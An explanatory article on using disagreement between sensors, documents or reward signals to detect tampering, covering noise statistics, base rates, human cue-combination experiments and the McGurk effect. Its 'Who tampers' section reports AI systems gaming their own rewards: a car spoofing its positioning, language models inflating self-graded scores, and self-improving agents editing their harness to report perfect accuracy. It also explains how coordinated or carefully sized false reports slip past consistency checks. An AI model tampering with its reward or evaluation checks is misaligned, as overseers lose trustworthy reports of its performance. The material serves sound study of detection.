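# Cross-channel inconsistency as a sign that an AI system's observations have been tampered with

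## What does it mean for channels to disagree, and what counts as tampering?

An AI system acts on reports about the world: pictures, distance measurements, documents, messages from people and, if it learns by trial and error, a score for how well it did. Two or more reports often concern the same thing. A car's camera and radar both detect the vehicle ahead, and a delivery company may have both a driver's photograph of a parcel and a report from the customer who ordered it. When two reports conflict, someone may have interfered with one of them. Security engineers and AI safety researchers have tried to use such conflicts as a warning sign. Neuroscientists study the related problem of how the brain comes to merge some sights and sounds into one event and keep others apart.

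Suppose a delivery robot has a camera, a satellite positioning receiver and a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. Its operator trains it with a reward, a number that the robot's learning software tries to maximize. The robot receives the reward when a photograph of the doorstep and a confirmation from the customer both show that the parcel arrived. Real machines carry more equipment. For example, the Dot robot from the American delivery company DoorDash has eight external cameras, four radar units and three lidars (Wessling, 2025, *DoorDash unveils Dot, its first commercial autonomous delivery robot*).

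A channel is any separate route by which information about the world reaches a system, such as a sensor, a document, the output of a software tool, or a reward signal. The robot has six, counting the reward. Several instruments can amount to one channel for an intruder. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, 2026) simulates a group of oil wells whose 15 instruments reach the operator through only three network gateways, so an intruder who controls one gateway controls several instruments at once.

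### How large a difference counts

A discrepancy is the difference between what two channels report about the same thing, judged against the difference expected from noise. Noise is the random error in any measurement. When it comes from many small independent causes added together, it tends to follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, whose width is usually measured by the standard deviation. About 68% of readings then fall within one standard deviation of the true value, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

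Suppose the robot's receiver has errors along the street with a standard deviation of 4 metres, and the robot can also find its position by matching the camera's view to a map, with a standard deviation of 3 metres. (Merging such readings into one estimate is called sensor fusion.) If the errors are independent, their variances add, so the gap between the two positions has a standard deviation of √(4² + 3²) = 5 metres. A gap of 5 metres is therefore unremarkable. A gap of 20 metres is four standard deviations, and noise alone would produce one that large about once in 16,000 comparisons. Even so, a robot that compared the positions every second would see a gap that large every four or five hours.

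The same idea extends to many sensors at once. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) sets two conditions for consistent readings. First, when the gaps between the readings and a model's predictions are squared, scaled by their expected noise and added up, the total should follow the chi-square distribution, as sums of squared normal errors do. Second, the signed differences in that total should switch between plus and minus about as often as chance predicts. The second condition is meant to catch an attacker who keeps every false reading small enough to pass as noise but leaves a pattern too regular to be random.

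### Innocent causes and the guilty one

A discrepancy between two of the robot's channels can have at least six causes, and only the last of them is guilty:

- Noise. Large errors are rare, but they happen, and the manufacturer may have understated how noisy the sensor is.
- A fault, in the sensor or in its surroundings. Pixels die, laser diodes weaken, mud covers the lidar's window, and radar echoes off reflective surfaces create ghost objects. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, catalogue such problems for cameras, lidar and radar, and have released software that injects 94 kinds of them into recorded data. Some faults pass by themselves, like that of a positioning receiver inside a tunnel.
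- Poor calibration. The robot's software needs to know exactly where each sensor points, and heat and vibration shift the mountings. *MambaFusion* (2026), a paper on combining cameras with lidar, cites studies in which the alignment between the two drifted by 0.5 to 2 degrees in deployed systems. At a distance of 20 metres, 2 degrees displaces an object by 70 centimetres.
- Delay. A robot moving at Dot's top speed of 20 miles an hour covers about 90 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so a camera image that arrives that late disagrees with a fresh lidar scan. Very short delays do little harm: in the robot tests of *Boxi* (2025), clock offsets below 5 milliseconds had a negligible effect on position estimates.
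- Two channels that observe different things. Light passes through a clean glass panel and sound does not, so a camera and an ultrasonic sensor can give opposite answers about the way ahead and both be working properly. The doorstep photograph may show a parcel at two o'clock, and the customer, home at six, may truthfully deny having it, because a thief came by at four.
- Tampering.

We expect two channels to agree because we assume that their noise matches its specification, both sensors work and are aligned, their clocks are synchronised, they observe the same thing, and nobody has interfered. A discrepancy shows that at least one of these assumptions is false, but not which one. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025), on flight control under attack, starts from the principle that sensors observing one physical process should be consistent with its dynamics unless an attacker has altered them, then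 points out that several earlier methods based on this principle ignored the noise in the unaltered sensors.

Finding the false assumption is harder than noticing the discrepancy. *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), a paper on industrial control systems, concluded that most methods for detecting sensor attacks could not tell an attack from a faulty reading. In the oil-well simulation, Aljumaily and colleagues compared instrument readings with a physical model of the wells and trained a classifier to attribute each deviation to a fault, the weather or an attack. At their main simulated site, the system detected every attack, after a median of 1.7 hours, but correctly classified only 42% of them as attacks when the alarm went off. Six hours later, the figure was 73%. Some confusion was unavoidable because the simulator made a slow drift in one failing sensor statistically similar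 to a slow falsification of one healthy sensor. Faults and attacks may be easier or harder to tell apart on real equipment.

Another of their results shows that an assumption can fail even when no sensor has failed. When they moved the whole system unchanged to a simulated site with a warmer climate and noisier instruments, it raised about 0.55 false alarms a day against a target of 0.05, and labelled every one an attack. Its model of normal operation was out of date, and refitting that model to 60 uneventful episodes from the new site brought the false alarm rate back below the target.

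Evidence from outside the disagreeing channels can help distinguish tampering from a fault. *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks* (2026) proposes reading computer logs alongside the physical measurements, on the grounds that an intruder and a worn-out part leave different traces in the logs.

### Alarms, base rates and AUROC

How seriously to take the guilty explanation depends partly on how common tampering is. A check that compares channels will sometimes raise an alarm when nobody has tampered. That is a false alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of untampered cases in which it happens. The base rate is the share of all cases that involve tampering, before anyone looks at the evidence. Bayes' rule combines them:

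P(tampering given alarm) = P(alarm given tampering) × P(tampering) / P(alarm)

When tampering is rare, most alarms can be false even if the check misses nothing. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats a well-known illustration by the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, in which a disease affects one person in 10,000 and a test for it has a false alarm rate of 1%. If the same rates applied to a million deliveries, 100 would involve tampering. A check that caught all 100 would also raise false alarms on 1% of the other 999,900, or 9,999 deliveries, so only about one alarm in a hundred would be genuine. A false alarm rate of one in a thousand would raise that to about one in eleven, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors of computer intrusions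 still had false alarm rates near one in a hundred.

The base rate also varies, rising when false reports are worth more or are easier to produce. For example, in 2025 a former driver pleaded guilty to conspiring to take more than $2.5 million from DoorDash for deliveries that never occurred, according to the Associated Press' *A DoorDash driver says he helped steal more than $2.5 million* (2025).

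Researchers often summarise a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector scores a random positive case (here, a tampered one) above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. It does not depend on the alarm threshold, which makes it useful for comparing detectors, as *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* explains for medical tests. It also does not depend on the base rate. Suppose that tampering raises a normally distributed suspicion score by two standard deviations. The AUROC is then high, at 0.92, but with the threshold three standard deviations above the untampered average, the check catches only 16 of the 100 tampered deliveries and raises about 1,350 false alarms.

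### Who tampers

Tampering is deliberate interference that makes a channel report something other than what its designers meant it to measure. Some changes to a channel are harmless, such as when a robot turns its camera and changes what the camera shows. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) say that an agent tampers with a reward's inputs when it changes the relation between observation and world "beyond its intended range of variation". In their toy example, an agent earns reward for the diamonds it appears to have collected, and can add fake ones to its view.

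A system can also collect reward it does not deserve while every measurement stays accurate. Suppose the robot drops the parcel in a puddle on the right doorstep, photographs it and gets the confirmation. It has exploited a badly chosen reward, and comparing channels will not reveal that. This is usually called reward hacking, though usage varies. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat interference with the measurement, which they call wireheading, as one kind of reward hacking.

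An outsider may spoof a sensor by feeding it a counterfeit signal that it accepts as real. Someone with a radio transmitter near the robot's route might reach the positioning receiver this way, but not the customer's phone. *Secure Safety Filter* assumes that an attacker can set the output of any sensor they reach to any value. How much the outsider knows about the check matters as much as which sensors they can reach. Aljumaily and colleagues tested an attacker who knew the physical relations their model checked and falsified seven instruments together to preserve those relations. The system raised an alarm in 45% of those episodes, compared with about 8% expected by chance, and identified an attack in 2%. The researchers suspect it did that well only because their attacker ignored how slowly the wells change temperature.

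A source may instead supply fabricated evidence, which can happen even when the equipment works perfectly. Small (2026), in *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery*, describes a driver in Austin, Texas, who accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent in an AI-generated picture of the food at the customer's door. The customer posted the picture beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like it, and DoorDash banned the driver. Drivers know from ordinary work that the company wants a photograph, but they probably know much less about how the company screens it. SlashGear's *DoorDash Bans Driver Using AI Images To Fake Deliveries* reports an unconfirmed suspicion that this driver also had access to the phone's location data and to photographs from earlier deliveries. Customers can fabricate evidence too. Husain's *Dubai café says customer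 used AI to fake a food delivery disaster* describes a café that accused a customer of using an AI-generated photograph to claim a refund. So when the doorstep photograph and the customer disagree, we can't assume that either is right.

The third possible tamperer is the system itself, which can raise its reward by interfering with how its operators compute or observe it. Such tampering is "deliberate" only in a loose sense, because a learning system needs no conscious plan. If it is able to interfere and gets more reward when it does, training favours interfering. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its positioning receiver, uses it to appear to be at the destination, and stops driving. Africa and Ting produced a simple case in the laboratory by having small language models grade their own work and using the grades as the reward. On a summarising task, one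 model's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. The same model, trained on an outside measure of quality, reached about 0.20 on both.

Such a system can tamper with whatever its own actions affect, which may be a lot. The delivery robot takes the doorstep photograph itself, so it controls one of the two pieces of evidence for its reward. It can influence the other, the customer's confirmation, only if it can also send messages urging people to press the button. Programs that rewrite their own code can tamper with even more. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) opens with a two-line edit that replaces a program's measured accuracy with 1.0 just before saving it. The paper's AI auditor read the published records of five self-improving systems and flagged at least one suspect edit in 18% of one system's iterations and 85%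 of another's. These findings are unconfirmed, and the auditor got about 90% of planted test cases right, so the true rates could differ noticeably. A learning system doesn't need to know anything about the check beforehand, because it can learn what passes from the attempts that earn reward.

### Two questions

Disagreement between channels shows that something is wrong with the assumptions about them. How strongly it suggests tampering is an open question, because disagreement can also have innocent causes and the answer depends on the base rate of tampering.

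Agreement between channels does not rule out tampering, because a check can miss a false report that is only slightly off, or several false reports that match. *Detection of Sensor Attack and Resilient State Estimation* (2018) derives a test in which, under the paper's assumptions, an alarm proves an attack, but the test can miss an attack small enough for its effect to look like noise. This somewhat limits the damage from a false position report, though a few metres can separate one doorstep from the next. There is no such limit for a yes-or-no report, such as the customer's confirmation. Coordinated tampering, which makes several channels agree on the same falsehood, leaves no discrepancy to find.

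Channels can also go wrong together without any tampering, which engineers call a common-mode fault. On 22 March 2026, a Serve Robotics delivery robot drove through the glass of a Chicago bus shelter. In GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), the company's chief executive explained that when one of the robot's three internal sensors fails, the others usually catch it, but this time all three had failed at once.

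## How do brains decide whether to merge two cues or keep them apart?

People often get several sensory signals about one thing, which psychologists call cues. They hear a speaker's voice and see the lips move, or see how wide a cup is and then feel its width when they grasp it. Two cues from one source give a better estimate together than either gives alone, but combining one person's voice with another person's lip movements produces nonsense. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, therefore divide the brain's task into two problems: which signals come from the same object, and how best to combine those that do. The second problem is simpler, and researchers answered it first.

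### Weighting cues by reliability

Suppose that two cues measure the same quantity, with independent, normally distributed errors centred on the true value. The most precise unbiased estimate is then a weighted average. Each cue's weight is proportional to 1 divided by its variance, a quantity that researchers call its reliability:

estimate = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁

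variance of the estimate = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two readings, and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. Someone looking for a ringing phone with a lit screen might judge its direction with a standard deviation of 1 degree by sight and 4 degrees by sound. The reliabilities are then 1 and 1/16, so vision gets a weight of 0.94 and hearing gets 0.06. The combined estimate has a standard deviation of 0.97 degrees, only slightly better than vision alone. If the screen were so dim that vision's standard deviation rose to 8 degrees, vision's weight would fall to 0.2 and hearing's would rise to 0.8. The same weighting can therefore explain why people trust their eyes, without a separate rule favoring vision.

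The best-known test of this formula in people is a 2002 experiment on sight and touch by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks. It is the main example in *Ideal-Observer Models of Cue Integration* (Landy, Banks and Knill, 2011). Four volunteers judged the height of a raised bar, about 55 millimetres on average. They saw it as a three-dimensional pattern of dots and felt it through motorised devices that pushed back against the thumb and index finger. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, people could reliably tell two bars apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, the figure was about 4% when the picture was clear and 20% when the dots were most scattered. These thresholds are proportional to the standard deviations, so the formula predicts a weight for vision of roughly 0.8 with the clear picture and 0.15 with the noisiest one.

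The experimenters then made the seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 millimetres and asked which bar of a pair was taller. As the picture got noisier, the perceived height moved from the seen value towards the felt one by about the predicted amount. When people used both senses, they also told bars apart about as well as the variance formula predicts. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so their brains must have set the weights within the one second each bar was present. None of the four participants noticed the conflicts.

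Later experiments mostly support weighting by reliability, though people do not always combine cues optimally. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, found optimal combination within touch alone. Volunteers judged the size of a disk held between thumb and finger, using the distance between the fingers and the way the disk's edge dented the skin. *Texture and haptic cues in slant discrimination* (2005) found that people gave more weight to the more reliable cue but did not reach the precision that the formula allows.

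More seriously, the formula assumes that both cues come from one source and includes no test of that assumption. Landy and colleagues give the example of a surface that looks upright according to one cue and tilted back by 60 degrees according to another. If the cues are equally reliable, the formula returns 30 degrees, which neither cue supports. The variance formula does not include the difference between the readings, so the estimate appears just as precise when the cues conflict widely as when they agree perfectly.

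The delivery robot would have the same trouble. Its satellite and camera positions have standard deviations of 4 and 3 metres, so the formula gives a combined standard deviation of 2.4 metres. If the two positions were 20 metres apart, the robot would place itself about 7 metres from the camera position and 13 metres from the satellite position, and would still report an error of 2.4 metres.

Ernst and Banks kept the conflicts between the senses below 11% of the bar's height and suggested that people might discount one of the senses if the conflict were larger.

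### One source or two

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, built a model that asks the missing question. Causal inference, in perception, means judging whether two signals come from one source or from two. The model begins with an assumption about how a sight and a sound arise:

- With probability p_common there is one source. Its position s comes from a normal distribution centred straight ahead with standard deviation σ_P, and both senses measure s, each with its own noise.
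- Otherwise there are two sources. Their positions, s_V for the sight and s_A for the sound, come independently from that same distribution, and each sense measures its own source.

The observer knows only the noisy readings, x_V from vision and x_A from hearing, and has to work backwards. The next step is to calculate how probable that pair of readings would be under each hypothesis. The true positions are unknown, so the calculation adds up the probabilities over every position they could have had:

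P(x_V, x_A given one source) = ∫ P(x_V given s) P(x_A given s) P(s) ds

P(x_V, x_A given two sources) = [∫ P(x_V given s_V) P(s_V) ds_V] × [∫ P(x_A given s_A) P(s_A) ds_A]

With one source, the same s has to explain both readings, so the first expression is large only when they are close together. Under the second hypothesis, the readings have nothing to do with each other. Writing L₁ and L₂ for the two results, Bayes' rule gives the probability of one source:

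P(one source given x_V, x_A) = L₁ p_common / [L₁ p_common + L₂ (1 − p_common)]

Finally, the observer has to say where the sound was. If there was certainly one source, the best answer would be the reliability-weighted average. If there were certainly two, the light would be irrelevant and the best answer would come from hearing alone. (In both cases, the expectation that things are straight ahead pulls the answer slightly towards the centre.) The observer is usually certain of neither, and the answer with the smallest average squared error is a mixture:

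estimate = P(one source) × merged estimate + P(two sources) × separate estimate

The earlier formula is the special case in which p_common equals 1.

We can apply this to the phone example, using only the difference between the seen and heard directions and ignoring the pull towards the centre to keep the arithmetic short. We assume that sources are spread around straight ahead with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and that one source and two are equally likely beforehand. If there is one source, the difference comes only from noise, so its variance is 1² + 4² = 17 and its standard deviation is 4.1 degrees. If there are two, their positions also differ, so the variance is 17 + 10² + 10² = 217 and the standard deviation is 14.7 degrees.

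At a difference of 5 degrees, the normal curve for one source has a height of 0.046 and the curve for two sources has a height of 0.026. The probability of one source is therefore 0.046 / (0.046 + 0.026), or about 0.64. At 15 degrees, the heights are 0.00013 and 0.016, and the probability of one source is below 0.01.

| Difference between light and sound | Probability of one source | Shift of the sound towards the light if the cues are always merged | Shift under causal inference |
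|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.78 | 0° | 0° |
| 5° | 0.64 | 4.7° | 3.0° |
| 10° | 0.19 | 9.4° | 1.8° |
| 15° | 0.008 | 14.1° | 0.1° |

Cues are thus mostly merged when they differ slightly, and gradually become more likely to be kept apart as the difference grows. At a difference of about 7 degrees, they are equally likely to have come from one source or two. Even when the cues agree perfectly, the probability of one source rises only from 0.5 to 0.78, because two unrelated sources sometimes happen to be in nearly the same direction.

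### Tests with lights and sounds

Körding and colleagues tested the model on a laboratory version of ventriloquism. Twenty students saw brief flashes, heard brief bursts of noise through headphones, or got both at once. Each flash or sound came from one of five positions between 10 degrees left and 10 degrees right of centre. After each trial, the students pressed one key for where they had seen the light and another for where they had heard the sound, without being told whether they were right. The researchers excluded one student who could hardly locate the sounds.

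The students reported the sound as closer to the light than it was, and this effect weakened as the distance between the two grew. They often gave different positions for the light and the sound, which they would not have done if they always merged the two. The causal inference model, with only four fitted parameters, accounted for 97% of the variance in 250 response frequencies. To check for overfitting, the researchers fitted the model to half of each student's trials, and it explained 96% of the variance in the other half.

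In the fitted model, vision had a standard deviation of about 2 degrees and hearing about 9, so merging every time would have moved the perceived location of the sound about 95% of the way to the light. The actual shifts were much smaller. In the model, this is because the prior probability of a common source was low, averaging 0.28. If the person looking for the phone had that prior, the probability of one source after the 5-degree conflict would be 0.41 instead of 0.64.

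The researchers also fitted several rival models to each student's answers and compared log likelihoods, which measure how probable the answers are under a model. Always merging did worst, at 311 below causal inference on average, and never merging was 25 below. Two earlier models, which included a tendency for lights and sounds to be close together but didn't explicitly represent whether they shared a source, were 18 and 22 below. These are natural logarithms, so even a gap of 18 means the answers are about 66 million times as probable under causal inference.

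Never merging did far better than always merging, perhaps partly because of the experiment's design. The light and sound were in different places in 20 of the 25 combinations, so treating them separately was often right. The ranking might differ in a room where most sights and sounds belong together.

The second test used data from an earlier experiment, in which people pointed to a sound and also said whether the sound and a light had one cause or two. They reported a common cause less often as the distance between the two grew, and the model explained 72% of the variance in those reports. The model also explained the strange finding that, when people reported two causes, they pointed slightly further from the light than the sound really was.

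Körding and colleagues explain this repulsion as a selection effect. Suppose the sound is straight ahead and the light is 5 degrees to the right. Hearing is noisy, so the sound sometimes seems to come from the right, near the light, and the person concludes that there is one source. The person therefore reports two sources mainly on trials where noise shifted the perceived sound to the left. Averaging only those trials makes it look as if the light pushed the perceived sound away, when the shift came from noise. Their model explained 87% of the variance in these shifts. The same selection effect would occur in a machine that flags large discrepancies. In the cases it flags, the measured gaps would on average be larger than the real ones.

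Many other experiments have found the same gradual change. *Coupling Causal Inference and Cross-Modal Recalibration* (2026), a review covering humans and other primates, reports that partial merging is common at intermediate distances, a pattern that models cannot explain if they always merge the cues.

### When one of the cues is simply wrong

Keeping cues apart makes sense for a light and a sound, because they can come from two different things. But a single surface cannot have two slants, and a robot cannot be in two places at once. If cues about one object conflict badly, at least one must be wrong, and a sensible observer would want to ignore it. Statisticians call a method robust if a few extreme readings can't move its answer far from the truth.

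Landy, Maloney and colleagues (1995), in *Measurement and Modeling of Depth Cue Combination*, argued that vision should be robust in this sense. They kept the weighted average as the basic rule, but wanted the weights to change with the scene and the process to degrade gracefully when the cues differ widely. They did not say exactly how a discrepant cue should lose its weight. Standard robust statistics don't help much with only two cues. A trimmed mean, for example, discards the most extreme few per cent of readings. That works with a hundred readings, but two readings are equally far from their average, so neither stands out as the one to discard.

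In *Robust cue integration* (2007), Knill proposed a way to decide based on the assumptions that make a cue informative. A tilted plate forms an elliptical outline in the eye, and the flatter the ellipse, the more tilted the plate appears. That inference works only if the plate is round. Most elliptical outlines come from round objects, but some come from oval ones. Knill's observer therefore assumes a mixture of shapes, for example 90% circles and 10% ellipses of various shapes.

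This belief changes how strongly the outline supports each possible slant. If every plate were round, the support would form a curve with a narrow peak around one slant and drop almost to nothing on either side. But an oval plate could produce the same outline at many different slants, so the chance that the plate is oval adds a low, wide curve underneath. The combined curve has a narrow peak and heavy tails, so far from the peak it falls off much more slowly than a normal curve.

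The observer combines the outline with a second cue, such as stereo vision (the small differences between the two eyes' images), by multiplying the two curves. When the cues nearly agree, their narrow peaks overlap and the product peaks between them, much as in the weighted average. When they disagree badly, the stereo peak sits over the outline's tail, which is almost flat there. Multiplying by the tail therefore hardly moves the peak, and the combined estimate stays close to the stereo one. Two normal curves would never do this, because a normally distributed cue shifts the estimate more the further away it is.

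Knill tested the idea on 16 students in two experiments. Wearing glasses that gave each eye its own image, they looked at elliptical disks covered in dots and turned a virtual rod until it appeared perpendicular to the disk. The stereo cue indicated a slant of 35 degrees in one experiment and 55 degrees in the other. Knill stretched or squashed the disks so that their outlines, if the disks were assumed to be circles, suggested slants up to about 25 degrees higher or lower.

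The outline had more influence when its conflict with stereo vision was small than when it was large. In a comparison between the experiments, two of the disks formed almost the same shape in the eye, so the outline should have been equally reliable in both cases. Yet its weight was 0.41 where it conflicted with stereo vision by 4 degrees and 0.15 where it conflicted by 26 degrees. It is therefore unlikely that the outline lost influence simply because it had become harder to measure.

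However, the students did not reject the outline completely. The weight they gave it levelled off above zero when it suggested a slant well above the stereo one. Knill's model predicts this, because an observer who has decided that a disk isn't a circle can still expect it to be roughly round. In the model's best fit, the students assumed that about 12% of the figures were non-circular in the first experiment and 4% in the second.

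Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, tested how people perceive the slant of a surface when stereo vision and texture indicate different slants. When the conflict was small, people perceived a weighted average. When it was large, the perceived slant followed one cue alone. The rejected cue was sometimes stereo and sometimes texture, and it was not necessarily the noisier of the two. Girshick and Banks could explain this by modelling both cues with heavy-tailed distributions, which allow either cue to lose its influence, even the one with lower variance.

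A badly conflicting cue lost influence in all of these experiments, but it lost all its influence in only some of them. Part of the difference may arise because Knill averaged over trials and people, which can make a sudden switch look gradual. He argues that switching alone would not explain his results, because the cue's weight would then have kept falling towards zero. More importantly for a machine, the outcome depends on the system's built-in assumptions about how each channel fails. If its designers assume that one channel never fails badly and another can, the system will follow the first in any large conflict between them.

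### What happens in the brain

A model can predict people's answers without describing what their brains do. *Cortical Hierarchies Perform Bayesian Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception* (Rohe and Noppeney, 2015) looked for the model's intermediate steps using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Five participants located either a burst of noise or a cloud of dots while both were present. The experimenters varied the position of each and how widely the dots were scattered, since a more widely scattered cloud is harder to locate.

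Causal inference again fit the behaviour best, though only modestly better than never merging. It explained 82% of the variance in the answers, compared with 79% for never merging and 61% for always merging. The average prior for a common source was 0.48, well above the 0.28 that Körding and colleagues had found. Such differences are unsurprising, because the prior should depend on the setting and the person's experience.

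Rohe and Noppeney then used each participant's fitted model to calculate four estimates of the source's position for every combination of stimuli: one from vision alone, one from hearing alone, one from merging the two, and the final mixture. They trained a program to recover these estimates from patterns of brain activity and compared how well it recovered each one in different regions. Early visual and auditory areas mainly represented the separate estimates. The rear part of the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain, mainly represented the merged estimate. Activity best matched the final mixture only further forward in the same groove.

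This map shows a tendency rather than a strict division, because the study had only five participants and no region was devoted exclusively to one kind of estimate. The participants also knew in advance which sense to report, so attention may have contributed to the pattern. Evidence about timing supports the same pattern. In *The neural dynamics of hierarchical Bayesian causal inference in multisensory perception*, Rohe, Ehlis and Noppeney (2019) recorded electrical activity from the scalp while people counted flashes and beeps. The brain first represented the two numbers independently, and later represented the average of the merged and separate estimates.

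If this is right, the brain keeps the separate estimates when it merges them. An engineer who wants to detect conflicts needs a system that does the same, because a system that keeps only the merged value can't compare the separate estimates.

### Corrections from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments have extended the model to new situations and found problems with some of its simplifications. *Crossmodal interaction of flashes and beeps across time and number* (2026) found that the model describes how flashes and beeps affect each other, and *Bayesian Causal Inference Accounts for Multisensory Filling-In at the Blind Spot* (2025) applied it to the part of the visual field where the eye has no receptors. *Prior expectations guide multisensory integration during face-to-face communication* (2025) found that people's expectations also affect whether they merge the signals they get from someone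 in front of them.

Most earlier models simplify by assuming that a sense is equally noisy in every direction and that people's expectations about position follow a normal curve. In *Distilling noise characteristics and prior expectations in multisensory causal inference*, Liu, Holland and colleagues (2026) instead fitted flexible curves to the answers of 15 people, who each completed 3,000 trials in which they located lights and sounds or said whether the two shared a location. Noise was lowest straight ahead and rose to the sides before levelling off, while the expectations had a narrow central peak with broader tails. Noise was also higher when a light and a sound were presented together.

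A conflict of 5 degrees straight ahead is therefore stronger evidence of two sources than the same conflict off to one side. A system with one fixed threshold would merge cues too readily in some places and split them too readily in others. Using noise measured from each sense alone would also make conflicts look more significant than they are.

People may also misjudge how noisy their own senses are. *Humans use underestimates of auditory spatial and temporal uncertainty for perceptual inference* (2025) compared models in which people know how imprecise their hearing is with models in which they may be mistaken, and found that people treat their hearing as more precise than it is. In the phone example, a person whose hearing has a standard deviation of 4 degrees but who assumes it is 2 would put the probability of one source at 0.36 for a 5-degree conflict, when it should be 0.64, and so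 would judge two sources more likely than one.

### A second source is not an attacker

These models assume that nobody is trying to deceive the observer. Landy and colleagues said in 1995 that any inconsistency between two depth cues comes from random error or from mistaken assumptions or calculations. The causal inference model allows for either one source or two, neither of them deceptive. At a 15-degree conflict, the probability of two sources in this model is above 0.99, but that is not the probability of tampering. The model has no tampering hypothesis, and adding one would require an estimate of how often tampering happens.

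It would also require an estimate of what tampering looks like. The positions of two untampered sources are independent, so the differences between them follow a predictable distribution with many large values, but an attacker chooses the difference. In the phone example, an attacker who could move the light and wanted to shift the perceived sound as far as possible would put the light about 6.5 degrees from the sound. Ignoring noise, this would shift the perceived sound by about 3.3 degrees, and one source would still look slightly more probable than two. Moving the light farther away would shift the perceived sound less. A fake light placed exactly where the sound is would make one source look even more probable.

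Even when the model correctly refuses to merge two cues, it does not identify which one to distrust. Without tampering, it doesn't need to, because the light and the sound are each where they seem to be. Robust combination does in effect choose between the cues, but it relies on assumptions about how cues fail when nobody has tampered with them. In Knill's model, a forged stereo signal would override an accurate outline, because the model assumes that only outlines can be badly misleading.

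Ventriloquists exploit the same habits by keeping the puppet close and moving its mouth in time with the words, so that the conflict between sight and sound is small enough for the audience to merge the two.

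## Do people and animals notice when their senses conflict?

Hardly anyone in a ventriloquist's audience could say how far the voice really was from the puppet's mouth, because their brains resolve the conflict between sight and sound without making them aware of it. A system meant to detect tampering has to register such conflicts, so it matters whether the brain keeps the original readings after merging them. A person could still find the conflict by comparing those readings, but not if the brain keeps only the merged value. Either could be true of the four people who didn't notice that Ernst and Banks's bar looked one height and felt another.

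### When merging destroys the evidence

Hillis, Ernst and colleagues (2002), in *Combining Sensory Information*, found a way to tell these situations apart. Their method relies on different pairs of readings having the same weighted average. The delivery robot, for example, gives its satellite position a weight of 0.36 and its camera position a weight of 0.64. If the satellite position were 16 metres too far up the street and the camera position 9 metres too far down it, the errors would cancel and the merged position would be right. The readings would be 25 metres apart, five times the standard deviation of the gap, but a robot that stored only the merged position would have no record that they had disagreed.

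The experimenters gave people the same kind of problem. On each trial, a participant examined three objects and had to pick the odd one out, using any difference they noticed. Two objects were identical, with cues that agreed, and the experimenters had changed one or both cues in the third. Suppose stereo vision and texture both indicate a slant of 30 degrees for two surfaces, but stereo indicates 36 degrees and texture 24 for the third. If the cues have equal weight, all three surfaces average 30 degrees. Someone who could consult either cue alone would find the odd surface, provided that 6 degrees is enough to notice, while someone who had only the average would have to guess and would be right a third of the time.

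When both cues were visual, people were worse at finding objects whose cues had been changed in opposite directions than they would have been with a single cue. Merging the cues had lost information that each one carried, which is why researchers call it mandatory fusion. When one cue came from sight and the other from touch, people did not have this problem and could still use each sense separately. So Ernst and Banks's participants probably still had both the seen and the felt height available but had no reason to compare them.

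Hillis and colleagues attribute the difference to how conflicts arise in ordinary life. Stereo and texture information from one patch of an image nearly always comes from one surface, so little is lost by averaging the two when they disagree. But a hand often touches one thing while the eyes look at another. Experiments with large slant conflicts by Knill and by Girshick and Banks showed that fusion has limits even within vision.

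Nardini, Bedford and Mareschal (2010), in *Fusion of Visual Cues Is Not Mandatory in Children*, found that six-year-olds did not fuse stereo and texture cues, and were better than adults at telling surfaces apart when the two cues conflicted. Children did not gain precision from combining the cues until about the age of 12. The researchers suggest that growing children need the conflicts as error signals, to learn how far to trust each cue while their bodies are still changing size.

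### Conflicts that become illusions

Adults can retain separate information from two senses and still perceive something that contradicts one or both of them. In ventriloquism, sight changes where a sound seems to come from, but sound can also change where a light seems to be. In a 2004 experiment, David Alais and David Burr paired clicks with blurred spots of light, moved the two up to 5 degrees in opposite directions, and asked people which of two such pairs was further to the left. The answers followed the light when the spot was 4 degrees wide, but followed the sound when it was 64 degrees wide. Alais and Burr had told participants to think of each pair as one event, like a ball hitting a screen, which encouraged merging. The experiment therefore shows how easily people can treat conflicting signals as one event, but not how often they would do so unprompted.

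In the McGurk effect, people hear a sound that neither channel contains. Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed a voice repeating "ba" onto a film of lips repeating "ga". In their 1976 report, 98% of 54 adults heard "da". People heard the voice correctly when they closed their eyes, and the illusion returned when they opened them. The illusion did not weaken for McGurk and MacDonald, even though they knew the trick and had watched the film hundreds of times. The strength of the effect varies across people and recordings, however. Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp found in 2015 that some people never experienced it and others always did.

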